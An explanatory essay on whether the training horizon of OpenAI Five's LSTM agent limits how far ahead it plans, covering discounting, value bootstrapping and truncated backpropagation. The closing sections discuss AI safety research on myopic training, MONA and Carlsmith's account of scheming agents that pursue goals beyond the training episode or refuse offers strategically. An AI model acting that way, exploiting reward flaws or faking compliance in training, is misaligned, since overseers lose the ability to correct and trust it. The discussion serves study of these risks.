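# Does the training horizon of an LSTM reinforcement-learning agent determine how far ahead it plans?

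## The question, and what "training horizon" and "planning horizon" can mean

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The people training it choose the stretch of time over which it learns, for example by setting how much a reward counts if it arrives ten minutes after the action. OpenAI Five, the OpenAI system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, was built around an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that carries a memory from one moment to the next. It seemed to follow strategies whose benefits took much longer to arrive than the stretch of time over which OpenAI had trained it. This gave some people reason to doubt the natural assumption that the choice also limits how far ahead the finished program can plan.

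The best-known version of the doubt comes from a forum comment. *Proposal*, by Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner on the discussion site LessWrong, suggested measuring how the computing power an agent needs grows with the complexity of its task. The writer Gwern Branwen replied, under the heading "Temporal Scaling Laws", that a law for the task's length in time was also missing. The reply mentions AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in February 2022, so it probably dates from then or later. Branwen asked who would have expected "a simple LSTM RNN" with a training horizon of "something like 1 minute" to learn "what looks like remarkable planning and foresight". An RNN is a recurrent neural network, the family that includes LSTMs. Branwen's example was the fight against Roshan, the strongest monster in the game, which sets a team back considerably at first and, by this account, benefits it 20 or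 30 minutes later.

Branwen argued that a task isn't necessarily harder to learn just because it is longer and spreads the same reward over more situations and choices. Theoretical bounds on "regret", the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible strategy, do grow with the length of the task. If that carried over to practice, an AI that matched people on short tasks would do badly on long ones, and strong short-term performance would always come first, as a warning. But regret can only accumulate, so it is bound to look worse over longer periods, and we can learn little from it about how well the best strategy copes with them. A chess program can foresee checkmate an hour away while a robot struggles to move the pawn within a second. Long games also leave time to recover from mistakes, and some long tasks may be hard only because an agent that explores at random almost never finds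 the reward.

OpenAI Five came last on that list, as a case where competence had surprised people. In the reply to Meulemans and colleagues, Branwen concluded only that it was not clear that AIs consistently do worse on longer tasks. As evidence, OpenAI Five was one striking anecdote. Branwen knew of no experiment that had varied the length of a task while holding everything else fixed, and spent much of the reply looking for a game in which someone could run one.

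*The Scale Problem in AI*, another forum post, defends the opposite intuition. It argues that a program that learns to predict the world from recorded stretches of fixed length L will struggle with anything that unfolds over much longer than L. Fifteen seconds of data might teach it how objects bump into each other, but hardly how people organise in politics. The post connects this to safety because elaborate deception requires planning for how one's behaviour will look much later. One commenter called the hypothesis "probably the biggest crux about timelines and takeoff speeds", meaning forecasts of when powerful AI arrives and how fast it then advances. Branwen replied that it was "a thin reed on which to rely".

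Much of this disagreement runs together things that an engineer would set separately. Pulling them apart requires some vocabulary.

### How such an agent learns

The agent is the program that learns. At every time step it receives an observation, picks an action, and may receive a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent receives more reward. An episode is one complete game or task.

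An action can affect everything that comes after it, so the learner credits it with all the rewards that follow, but usually shrinks the late ones. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the agent tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of its face value. In general the weight falls to about 37% after 1/(1−γ) steps, and that delay is the discount horizon. The word "horizon" is a little unfortunate, because nothing stops there. A reward at twice the discount horizon still counts for about 14%, and at three times for about 5%. It measures how fast the future fades.

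Waiting until the end of a long game to judge each action would be slow and noisy, since thousands of other actions also contributed to the result. So alongside its policy, the agent learns a value function, which estimates the discounted reward still to come from the current situation. If the estimate is 3 for the current position and 5 for the position an action leads to, the learner can credit the action immediately, before any of the extra reward arrives. Using the estimate in place of rewards not yet seen is called bootstrapping. It works only as well as the estimate does, and the estimate is poor early in training.

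The LSTM gives the agent memory. At each step it combines the new observation with its hidden state, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step, to produce an updated hidden state. Learned "gates" control how much of the old memory it keeps and how much new information it adds. In OpenAI Five, both the policy and the value function take the LSTM's state as input. The hidden state is the network's only internal memory, so if the agent formed an intention thirty seconds ago and still has it, that intention must be encoded in the hidden state.

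To improve a network, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would have changed the result. With an LSTM, this calculation has to run backwards in time, because the output at step 100 depends on the hidden state from step 99, which depends on the one from step 98, and so on. Engineers call this backpropagation through time. Running it over thousands of steps takes a lot of memory and computation, so they usually cut the chain after a fixed number of steps, which is called truncated backpropagation through time. The steps between two cuts form the backpropagation window.

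The cut affects only learning. While the agent plays, the hidden state carries across window boundaries for the whole game, so something the network stored in the first minute can in principle still be there in the fortieth. But because of the cut, the network gets no direct training signal that storing it was useful.

### OpenAI Five and its training spans

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main structure in the opposing base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built its team, OpenAI Five. The game runs at 30 frames per second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made a decision every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 in a 45-minute game. The paper compares this with about 80 moves in a game of chess and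 150 in a game of Go.

Five copies of the same network, with shared parameters but separate hidden states, each controlled one hero. The network had about 159 million parameters, 84% of them in a single LSTM layer of 4096 units. At every step, each copy received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game, then chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero.

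The system learned by self-play over ten months, without recordings of human games. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. The learning algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes an action more likely when it turned out better than the value function had predicted, and limits how far one update can move the policy. Besides the reward for winning, OpenAI gave shaped reward for intermediate results such as collecting resources. The engineers also scripted some decisions, including the order in which heroes bought items. This matters for any claim about foresight because saving up for the right item is one of the more obviously long-term parts of Dota 2.

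The table lists several time spans involved in the training, using the settings of Berner and colleagues and converting steps to game time at 0.133 seconds each.

| Training span | Steps | Game time | What it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation window | 16 | 2.1 s | How far back the learning signal travels through the LSTM |
| Advantage smoothing (λ = 0.95) | about 20 | 2.7 s | How soon the learner relies on the value function instead of on rewards received |
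| Segment | 256 | 34 s | How much play goes to the learner at one time |
| Discount horizon at the start | 450 | 60 s | How fast the weight of later rewards fades |
| Discount horizon at the end | 6,300 | 840 s (14 min) | The same, after OpenAI had raised it |
| Episode | about 20,000 | about 45 min | The length of a complete game |

Advantage smoothing needs some explanation. The advantage of an action is how much better things went after it than the value function had led the learner to expect. At each step the learner can compute a surprise,

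δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation),

where V is the value function. OpenAI's method, Generalized Advantage Estimation, adds up the surprises from the present step onwards and multiplies each later one by a further factor of γλ. With λ = 0.95 and γ very close to 1, the weight of a surprise falls to about 37% after 20 steps. (The paper prints this as 1/λ = 20, evidently meaning 1/(1−λ).) This is a second kind of fading, and it is easy to confuse with discounting. It fades surprises. A reward expected ten minutes from now can still enter the calculation at once, through V, if the value function has learned to expect it.

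Berner and colleagues chose the segment length for logistical reasons. Early in the project, the machines that played the games sent the learner a whole game at a time, so the data could be several hours old when it arrived. Updates from such data were often useless or harmful. The final system sent 256 steps at a time. Because 256 is far more than 20, they expected to lose little by cutting the sum of surprises there.

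The only span of game time in the table that fits Branwen's horizon of about one minute is the discount horizon at the start of training. The only other minute in the paper is real time. The games ran at roughly half speed, so a machine needed about a minute to produce a segment of 34 game seconds. For the agent that beat the champions, one minute is too short by a factor of 14. OpenAI had raised the discount horizon to 840 seconds by then because longer horizons made the agent play better.

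The correction greatly changes how surprising the claim is. With a discount horizon of 60 seconds, a reward 20 minutes away counts for about two billionths of its undiscounted value, and it would be puzzling if an agent worked toward it. With a horizon of 840 seconds, the same reward counts for about 24%, so the agent has an ordinary incentive to work toward it, provided it can learn the connection between its actions and the reward.

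Part of the puzzle remains, though, because the backpropagation window was 16 steps throughout training, a little over two seconds, whatever the discount factor. The claim that OpenAI Five planned far beyond its training horizon has a stronger case if that horizon is the two seconds rather than the minute, but it is then a different claim. The discount factor determines which outcomes the agent has reason to pursue, while the window determines how directly it can learn to remember information that helps achieve them. Berner and colleagues use "horizon" for the discount horizon, and call it a proxy for the long-term credit assignment the agent can perform, meaning its ability to connect an outcome with the much earlier actions that caused it.

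In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) use "horizon" to mean the distance to the goal, which matches none of the rows above. They study agents that learn to reach nearby goals and should then succeed at distant ones.

### Three measures of planning

"Planning horizon" is, if anything, the vaguer of the two terms. For some agents its meaning is obvious. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, searched through possible continuations of the game before each move, and we can look up how deep it searched. A commenter on *The Scale Problem in AI* pointed out that when an agent has a separate world model and planner, their timescales are mostly independent, so the planner can look a year ahead using a model that learned from fifteen-minute recordings, and the only open question is how good its predictions will be. OpenAI Five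 had no separate planner. Its LSTM updated its hidden state after each observation, and the system drew an action from the resulting probabilities. If it planned, it did so within that calculation, to a depth that nobody had set.

So researchers have to infer planning from something they can observe, and there are at least three candidates.

Payoff delay is the time between an action that sacrifices something and the first reward that makes up for the sacrifice. Branwen's example concerns this delay. An observer can measure it without looking inside the agent, by watching the game with a list of the rewards. The observer needs the list because shaped reward can arrive within seconds of an action that looks to a human player like preparation for the end of the game.

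Lead time is how long before an event or action it can be predicted from the hidden state. To measure it, researchers train a probe (called a decoder in the OpenAI Five papers), a small model that reads one specified fact out of another network's internal state. If a probe can predict from the hidden state that a hero will attack a certain tower 30 seconds from now, the lead time is 30 seconds. This measure gets closer to what the network represents, but a network can predict an event without intending to cause it. Some events in Dota 2 are also easy to predict from the map, so a long lead time is more informative when the probe predicts better from the hidden state than from the observation alone.

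A causal plan is the most demanding of the three. It is a readable representation of future actions, and altering it changes what the agent does. To show that an agent has one, a researcher has to find where the network seems to represent "go left, then up", change it to "go right", and see the agent go right. If the agent carries on as before, the representation was a by-product and something else drives the behaviour.

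An agent can have a long payoff delay and a long lead time without having a causal plan. In an artificial example, a corridor has 1,000 rooms, with a large reward in the last one and a small penalty for every step. The agent has learned only to step right in every room, and its hidden state contains only the number of the present room. The payoff delay is long because the agent accumulates penalties for 999 steps before it gets the reward. The lead time is just as long because a probe can use the room number to calculate exactly when the agent will arrive. But the agent has no causal plan, because it still steps right when the room number in its hidden state is replaced with any other.

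This is how a long strategy can come from reacting well at each step. The agent in the corridor never needs to consider room 1,000, because in each room it can use a value function to choose the better neighbouring room. Bootstrapping can build this value function gradually, from the end backwards. The second-to-last room gains value because it leads to the last one, then the room before it gains value, and so on until the values rise along the whole corridor towards the reward. Training has then already accounted for the distant reward, so during play the agent only has to move to the neighbouring room with the higher value.

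*The Scale Problem in AI* concedes something similar, though it is generally pessimistic about long timescales. A train journey takes hours, but it is made up of short-term facts (when the vehicle moves, you move with it), and a program that has learned them can probably extrapolate to the whole trip. The post also says that short recordings are less of a handicap when the environment is fully observable, because the present situation then contains everything needed to predict the next one.

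Dota 2 lies somewhere in between. Much of the information a long strategy requires is in the observation at every step, such as the heroes' health, the state of the buildings and the items a team already has, so the network doesn't have to remember it. OpenAI sometimes added more. In October 2018 it changed the network's inputs to include the timing of Roshan's appearances, which human players have to track, and later that month it added the timing of other events. But each team sees only the part of the map near its own units and buildings, and an enemy hero who leaves that area drops out of the observation. A team may also face two equally good courses of action and need to choose one and stick to it. In these situations the best next action depends on information missing from the current observation, and an agent that acts well has to carry that information in the hidden state.

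## What theory says each training span can and cannot limit

The training spans of OpenAI Five limit different things, and most of them limit planning only by degree. The discount factor reduces the value of a late reward, but never to zero. The segment and the smoothing of advantages would be severe limits without a value function, but they matter much less with a good one. The backpropagation window restricts what the network learns to remember. Only the episode comes close to a hard limit, and it limits what training rewards, which isn't quite the same as what the trained agent pursues.

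### Discounting sets a price on delay

Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward now and receive 5 units n steps later. The trade is worthwhile if

5γⁿ > 1, that is, if n < ln 5 / (−ln γ).

When γ is close to 1, −ln γ is approximately 1 − γ, so the longest acceptable delay is about H × ln 5, or 1.6 times the discount horizon H. In general, a payoff b times as large as the immediate loss is worth a delay of up to H × ln b. The table applies this formula to the first and last values of H in OpenAI Five's training and to 180 seconds, the value at which OpenAI started a second training run, Rerun.

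| Discount horizon | Longest delay if the payoff is 2 × the cost | 5 × the cost | 100 × the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 42 s | 97 s | 4.6 min |
| 180 s | 2.1 min | 290 s | 13.8 min |
| 840 s | 9.7 min | 22.5 min | 64 min |

A large enough reward can justify any delay at any horizon. But the acceptable delay grows only with the logarithm of the reward, while it grows in direct proportion to the horizon, so the size of the reward matters much less. Raising the reward from 5 to 100 times the sacrifice less than triples the acceptable delay, while a horizon 14 times as long makes it 14 times as long. Branwen's Roshan example involved a delay of 20 or 30 minutes. With a horizon of 840 seconds, a reward that arrives all at once has to be 4.2 times the sacrifice after 20 minutes and 8.5 times after 30 minutes. With a horizon of 60 seconds, the reward after 20 minutes has to be almost 500 million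 times the sacrifice.

Discounting limits how much an agent can lose by ignoring everything beyond some point. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) cites an older result that, with discounting, a planner can come within any chosen margin of the best policy by looking only a finite distance ahead. If rewards are never negative and have a maximum size, everything after step N can contribute at most a fraction γᴺ of the largest possible total. That fraction falls to 1% at 4.6 discount horizons. A planner with H = 60 seconds could therefore ignore everything after 4.6 minutes and lose at most 1% of the largest possible total. With H = 840 seconds, it would have to look 64 minutes ahead for the same guarantee, and most games of Dota 2 are over by then.

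Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, which introduced the method OpenAI Five used to compute advantages, describe discounting more bluntly, as dropping the effects of an action that come much more than 1/(1−γ) steps later. This approximation is fine for effects of ordinary size. They also discount for a different reason, since they assume the real goal is the undiscounted total reward and use γ to reduce the noise from late rewards. In practice, that noise makes the limit somewhat stricter. A reward with a weight of two billionths has some influence on the best policy in theory, but no realistic amount of training would be enough to detect it.

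Discounting also matters only if the agent has to choose between an earlier benefit and a later one. Suppose that in the corridor of 1,000 rooms, the agent receives the small penalty at every time step, whatever it does. Going right is then the best policy at any γ above zero, because no other choice brings anything better sooner. The payoff delay is 999 steps even if the discount horizon is only 10. However, an agent may not be able to learn this policy. With γ = 0.9, the weight of the final reward in the first room is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use.

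### When a longer horizon stops mattering, and when it does harm

Lengthening the horizon can change the best policy more than once. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two small examples in which an agent chooses between a left and a right branch. In one, the best choice switches from left to right at γ = 0.5. In the other, left is best for very small and very large γ, and right is best in between. The second pattern occurs, for instance, if the left branch gives a reward of 1 immediately and 5 two steps later, while the right branch gives 5 after one step. Left is then worth 1 + 5γ² and right is worth 5γ, so left is better when γ is below about 0.28 or above about 0.72, and right is better in between.

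This switching eventually stops if the task is finite. The standard formal model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every γ above a certain threshold. Such a policy is now called Blackwell optimal. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) explains why the threshold exists. The discounted reward of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two different ratios of this kind can cross only finitely many times. After the last crossing, the ranking of the policies no longer changes. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the result as a division of the range of discount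 factors into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

If γ is above the threshold, an agent that finds the best policy for it acts just as an infinitely patient agent would, even though its discount horizon is finite. But the threshold can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite results showing that, in a partly random environment with n states, the horizon required, 1/(1−γ), can grow like 2 to the power n/3. At that rate, 60 states could require a horizon on the order of a million steps. Dota 2 has vastly more states, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a horizon of 6,300 steps is past the threshold, although it may be.

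Trial and error wouldn't easily settle this either. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) shows that a policy can be optimal at one discount factor, stop being optimal at a higher one, and become optimal again at a still higher one. So if an engineer lengthens the horizon slightly and sees no change, lengthening it further could still make a difference. The theory also concerns exactly optimal policies. A 1969 extension, on which Allamigeon and colleagues build, covers two-player games between opponents who both see the complete state, with only one player acting in each state. It doesn't cover Dota 2, where both teams act at once and each sees only part of the map.

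With limited data, a longer planning horizon can make the learned policy worse. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) proved this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* for an agent that estimates a model of its environment from data and then computes the best policy for that model. The agent plans with a discount factor γ, but its policy is evaluated with a larger one, γ_eval. The smaller γ gives a shorter horizon, which can improve the policy only when the model is inexact. With an exact model, planning with γ_eval is always at least as good.

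Their explanation is that the horizon controls the complexity of planning, much as the number of adjustable parameters controls the complexity of a statistical fit. With a very short horizon, few policies can come out as optimal, whatever the errors in the model. A longer horizon admits more policies, including some that look good only because of those errors. *POMRL* (2022) restates their bound for tasks with non-negative, bounded rewards. The bound has two parts, the loss from looking less far ahead and the loss from errors in the model, which disappears as the data grow without limit. The best horizon balances the two, so it lengthens with more data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined this in randomly generated MDPs, using 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 short recordings). Intermediate discount factors worked best,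 and the best one rose as the model became more accurate.

How much a short horizon costs also depends on the task. For accurate models, Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of a task that keep the loss small. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, give one of their bounds as

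loss ≤ (δ/2) × κ × (γ* − γ) / [(1 − γ*)(1 − γ*(1 − δ/2))].

Here γ* is a discount factor above the Blackwell threshold, and γ is the smaller one used for planning. κ is the largest difference in value between any two states. δ measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state, from 0 (no influence) to 2 (complete control). If δ is 0, the agent can consider only the immediate reward without any loss, because its actions don't affect the future. In Dota 2, δ is at the other extreme because moving a hero determines where that hero will be.

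Lefebvre and Durand extend the argument to tasks in which the agent doesn't see the full state. If several states look the same, the agent deals with an average over them, and averages vary less than the things averaged. Under some conditions this lowers both κ and δ as the agent experiences them, so a short horizon may do less harm. One condition is that the agent's summary of its observations preserves everything relevant to identifying the state. That is a strong assumption for an LSTM, particularly if it learned to remember from two-second windows.

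These results on estimated models do not apply directly to OpenAI Five, which learned no separate model of the game and had enormous amounts of data. But something similar happens in agents without a model. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports that TD3, a standard algorithm for learning continuous movements, got worse once the discount horizon exceeded 100 steps, even though the task ended after a finite time. The paper suggests that practical algorithms have a largest workable discount factor. If so, it varies greatly between systems, since OpenAI Five's final horizon was 63 times that 100-step horizon.

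### How a distant reward reaches an early action

A segment of OpenAI Five's play lasts 34 seconds, so an action and a consequence ten minutes later are never in the same segment. The value function has to connect them. Schulman and colleagues write the advantage of an action at step t, estimated from the next k steps, as

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ),

where sₜ is the situation at step t. The learner has observed the first k rewards. The term γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) stands in for all the later ones, however distant.

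Suppose an early choice leads to a reward of 1 at the end of the 25th segment after it. Twenty-five segments of 256 steps make 6,400 steps, just over the final discount horizon of 6,300. The credit gets back to the choice as follows:

1. At first the value function doesn't reflect the reward anywhere. When the learner receives the 25th segment, the reward is in the data, and the estimates rise for the situations leading up to it. At the start of the segment the correct value is 0.96, because 256 steps of discounting cost about 4%.
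2. Later, perhaps from a different game, the learner receives a segment that ends in a situation like the start of that one. This segment contains no reward, but the value function now gives about 0.96 for its last situation. That end value becomes the target for the segment, and the estimates rise there too, to about 0.92 at its start.
3. The start of this segment then supplies the end value for the one before, and so on. After 24 such transfers, the value function gives about 0.36 for the situation that follows the early choice.
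4. If the alternative leads to a situation with a lower value, the learner sees the difference one step after the choice. It makes the better action more likely, although the reward is still 14 minutes away.

The first setting of the discount factor, with a horizon of 450 steps, would have reduced the value to 57% of what it was at each segment in this chain, leaving less than a millionth after 25 segments. The value of a distant reward can pass across segment boundaries, but the discount factor determines how much of it remains.

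Berner and colleagues also trained the same network to estimate the probability of winning. In the last segment of a game, the target at every step is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In every earlier segment, the target is the network's own estimate at the end of that segment. They compare this method with how they trained value functions, and report that its predictions were reasonably accurate and well-calibrated.

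Each transfer may have covered less than a segment. At λ = 0.95, the weight on later prediction errors decays over about 20 steps. If the learner smoothed the value function's targets in the same way, most of the information would have moved back only about 20 steps per update, and the chain would have needed some 300 transfers instead of 24. Even then, the number of transfers was hardly the bottleneck, because by early April 2019 OpenAI Five had been through about 220,000 iterations of 32 gradient steps each, or about seven million gradient steps.

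A poor value function is a more serious concern. If it gives the same estimate after the good choice and the bad one, the learner has no reason to prefer either. A systematic error can be worse than no information. Schulman and colleagues point out that noise averages out with more data, but bias can lead the algorithm to a poor solution even with unlimited data. Setting the fading factor γ below 1 biases learning about the undiscounted total however good the value function is, while setting the other fading factor, λ, below 1 does so only if the value function is wrong.

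*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) bounds the harm from an inaccurate value estimate. If the estimate is off by ε in every state and the agent always picks the action with the best immediate reward plus estimated value, its policy can fall short of the best one by on the order of γε/(1−γ) in the worst case. With OpenAI Five's final γ, that is about 6,300ε. If the agent optimises over k steps before relying on the estimate, the bound improves to the order of γᵏε/(1−γᵏ), or roughly 310ε for 20 steps and 24ε for 256 steps. A long discount horizon therefore makes the agent much more dependent on a good value function.

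But this is a worst case. Sun and colleagues constructed an example in which small errors reverse the ranking of the actions. An error that raises all the estimates equally wouldn't change any decision. Their analysis also covers a fixed estimate from an outside source, such as one learned from an expert's demonstrations. By contrast, OpenAI Five's value function kept learning from new games, each of which ended in a real win or loss that could correct it.

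### Making a long task short by changing the reward

In some cases a learner with a very short horizon can find the best long-term policy exactly. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the usual discounted sum of these new rewards, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

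The result holds only if the objective is the discounted sum of rewards, with the same γ as in the shaping term, and the potential depends only on the state. If the task ends, the potential of the final state must also be zero, or it acts as an extra reward. A plain bonus for an intermediate success generally doesn't qualify. Suppose Φ is 1 once a team has destroyed a certain tower and 0 before. Proper shaping then adds about 1 to the reward when the tower falls, but subtracts 1 − γ at every later step. If these deductions continued forever, their discounted sum would exactly cancel the bonus. Without them, the bonus gives the team an extra reason to destroy the tower, even when doing so makes winning less likely. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that OpenAI's shaped rewards for things like gold and towers left the best strategy unchanged, though they may have been very useful in training.

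The choice of potential Φ determines how much easier the task becomes. Sun and colleagues show that if Φ is the value function of the optimal policy, an agent can plan just one step ahead and maximise the next shaped reward, because Φ already accounts for later rewards. If Φ is imperfect, the agent has to plan further ahead, and how much further depends on the error in Φ.

Generalized Advantage Estimation can be read in the same way. Schulman and colleagues show that the surprise δ equals the shaped reward when the learned value function is the potential. The learner then sums these shaped rewards using the steeper discount factor γλ. In OpenAI Five, this shortened the problem's horizon from 6,300 steps to about 20, provided that the value function was accurate. Rewards far more than 20 steps ahead still shaped the agent's behaviour.

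*Reward Tweaking* learns a new reward function, rather than adding a potential, so that a learner with a short horizon ends up maximising the total reward of the original task. At γ = 0.99, the highest setting at which TD3 still learned properly, this raised the average score over five training runs from about 3,200 to about 3,400. At shorter horizons the new reward was harder to learn, and the results varied more between runs. This is a modest gain from one algorithm. Still, which distant outcomes an agent's training favours depends on what the reward already takes into account, as well as on the discount factor.

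### What the backpropagation window cuts off

The backpropagation window has a different effect, because it concerns how the network learns to use its memory. Let hₜ be the LSTM's hidden state at step t, θ its weights, and Lₜ the training loss at step t, the number that training tries to reduce. If the learner followed every influence back through time, the gradient would be

dLₜ/dθ = Σₖ (∂Lₜ/∂hₜ) × (∂hₜ/∂hₖ) × (∂hₖ/∂θ), summed over all steps k up to t.

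The last factor is the direct effect of the weights on the hidden state at step k, and the middle factor is the effect of that hidden state on the one at step t. So each term measures how writing something different into memory at step k would have changed the result at step t. Truncation deletes every term where k comes before the window starts. In OpenAI Five, the first step of a window has one term and the last has 16. The average is 8.5, so the learning signal typically reached back only about a second.

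The loss itself can still depend on the distant future. In simplified form it is

Lₜ = −Âₜ × log π(aₜ | hₜ) + c × (V(hₜ) − Gₜ)²,

where π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability of the action the agent took, Âₜ is the estimated advantage of that action, Gₜ is the target for the value function and c is a constant. The learner computes Âₜ and Gₜ before it calculates the gradient, and treats them as fixed numbers. Through bootstrapping, they can reflect a reward 14 minutes away. Nothing in them depends on the length of the window. Even with a window of one step, the network could learn a value function with a 14-minute horizon, as long as its inputs at that step contained the necessary information.

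Truncation becomes a problem when the agent needs information that is no longer in its observation. Suppose an agent sees a code, either 3 or 7, then walks for two minutes and has to enter the code to open a door. When the agent sees the code, its next actions are the same either way, and so is its expected reward, since both codes open the door equally well. The network needs the code 900 steps later, but the gradient from the door goes back at most 15 steps, so truncation removes every gradient term that would have taught the network to store the code.

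If the agent instead sees whether the treasure behind the door is large or small, the expected reward changes at once, so the value function becomes more accurate as soon as the network encodes the treasure's size. Each later window begins with a hidden state that contains this information, and the network predicts reward better within that window if it keeps it. A series of short windows can therefore teach the network to remember something for two minutes. Short windows hinder learning to remember only when the information has no immediate use, even for predicting reward, and becomes useful later.

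An LSTM may also remember for longer than its training required. It applies the same weights at every step, so if it has learned to preserve a number over one window, it may preserve that number over many. But training does little to make this reliable, because small differences in how much a memory fades per step have little effect within a window. A memory that keeps 99% of its strength per step still has 85% after 16 steps, and one that keeps 99.9% has 98%. After 900 steps, the first has about 0.01% left and the second has 41%.

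This narrows down which long-term strategies the two-second window should have made difficult for OpenAI Five to learn. The place where an enemy hero disappeared affects the danger, and therefore the expected reward, so training encourages the network to encode it immediately. A decision between two equally good routes is more like the code, since the expected reward is the same for both routes. Even then, the network gets some training signal for sticking to one route, because a hero that switches every second wastes time, and the effect begins to show within one window.

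### Agents that train for immediate reward only

Some AI safety researchers have proposed setting γ to zero. In this approach, called myopic training, a supervisor scores each action when the agent takes it, and the agent learns to maximise only the next score. They hope that such an agent has no incentive to pursue long schemes its supervisors wouldn't want. As with OpenAI Five, we can ask whether the discount horizon, here the shortest possible, also limits how far ahead the agent thinks.

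There is a strong argument that training an agent with γ = 0 on a supervisor's scores wouldn't limit how far ahead it plans. For the agent to do anything useful over long periods, the score has to reflect what an action will lead to later. Suppose the supervisor scores perfectly, so that the score M(s, a) equals the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The agent then has to predict the same quantity as one that learns from ordinary rewards with a long horizon. If predicting it takes several steps of looking ahead, training favours looking ahead in both cases.

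The argument also works in reverse. For any score M, we can define an ordinary reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × maxₐ′ M(s′, a′),

and M is then the optimal long-term value of each action under R. So every myopic training scheme has a long-horizon counterpart with the same best policy. This is closely related to shaping with the optimal value function, where putting the foresight into the reward made a one-step horizon sufficient. In either case the foresight comes from somewhere, and the supervisor may find it very hard to supply. Someone who trains a Go program by its results only has to recognise a win, but someone who scores every move has to understand the game better than the program does.

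Defenders of myopic training mainly reply by accepting that it needn't produce myopic thinking and defending it on other grounds. With an ordinary reward, a small mistake can make an extreme strategy optimal, because the agent searches for whatever brings the most reward over a long time. A supervisor who scores single actions is likely to disapprove of the steps of such a strategy, even if the scores are slightly inaccurate. Converting the scores into rewards would also be inefficient, since the agent would have to work out again which actions deserve credit. Sceptics respond that a supervisor who judges actions by their predicted results can misjudge them in much the same way, and that one who can't predict the results won't be able to train a very capable agent. Much depends on whether people can judge an action well without estimating its consequences and whether the supervisor is more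 capable than the agent, and the mathematical equivalence doesn't settle either question.

Google DeepMind researchers have since developed a method of this kind, called MONA, which David Lindner discussed on the podcast AXRP (2025). The agent optimises each action myopically, based on whether a person thinks the action is generally a good one. This is meant to prevent the agent from exploiting flaws in the reward over several steps. The short horizon limits what the agent optimises during training, while the person's approval is supposed to take the long term into account.

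In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asks whether an agent could care about things that happen after the period in which training rewards it. He distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the natural unit the engineers reward, such as a game of chess. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actively penalises the agent for failing to optimise. If training lasts six months, the incentivized episode can't be longer than that, because consequences that take longer can't have influenced an update.

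Of all the spans, this comes closest to a hard limit, but it limits only the pressure from training. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It could learn to want coins within ten minutes or coins for all time. As long as the two goals lead to the same behaviour during training, they earn the same reward, and the updates don't directly favour either. Which goal the agent learns may depend on something else, such as which is simpler for the network to represent.

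In Carlsmith's view, goals don't normally have a time limit, and adding one might take extra work. The agent may also measure time in steps or words instead of minutes, so a limit it learned in training might not correspond to the same period elsewhere. But he also argues that training will penalise a longer-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces the agent's reward within the episode. Engineers can create such conflicts on purpose, for example by offering the gold-coin agent fewer coins now in exchange for more after the ten minutes, and training it to refuse. Carlsmith expects this to work better before the agent understands that it is in training, since an agent that understands this might refuse the offer for strategic reasons.

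The argument assumes that the agent has goals that could extend past the end of a game. This is a stronger assumption than that the agent plays well. OpenAI Five only played Dota 2, so it is hard to say what it would mean for the agent to want something to happen after the game ends.

Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a convenient unit of training, such as an episode, is the period that training rewards. He cites 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could take 1 unit of reward for itself each day or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Each day was a separate episode, so an agent that cared only about its own day should never give. Simple policy-gradient agents, from the same family as PPO, behaved that way. But with some settings, Q-learning agents gave almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm ignored the rewards of later days. Similarly, OpenAI Five's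 value function carries reward across the whole game, so it would be a mistake to treat the 34 seconds that reach the learner together as the period that training rewards.

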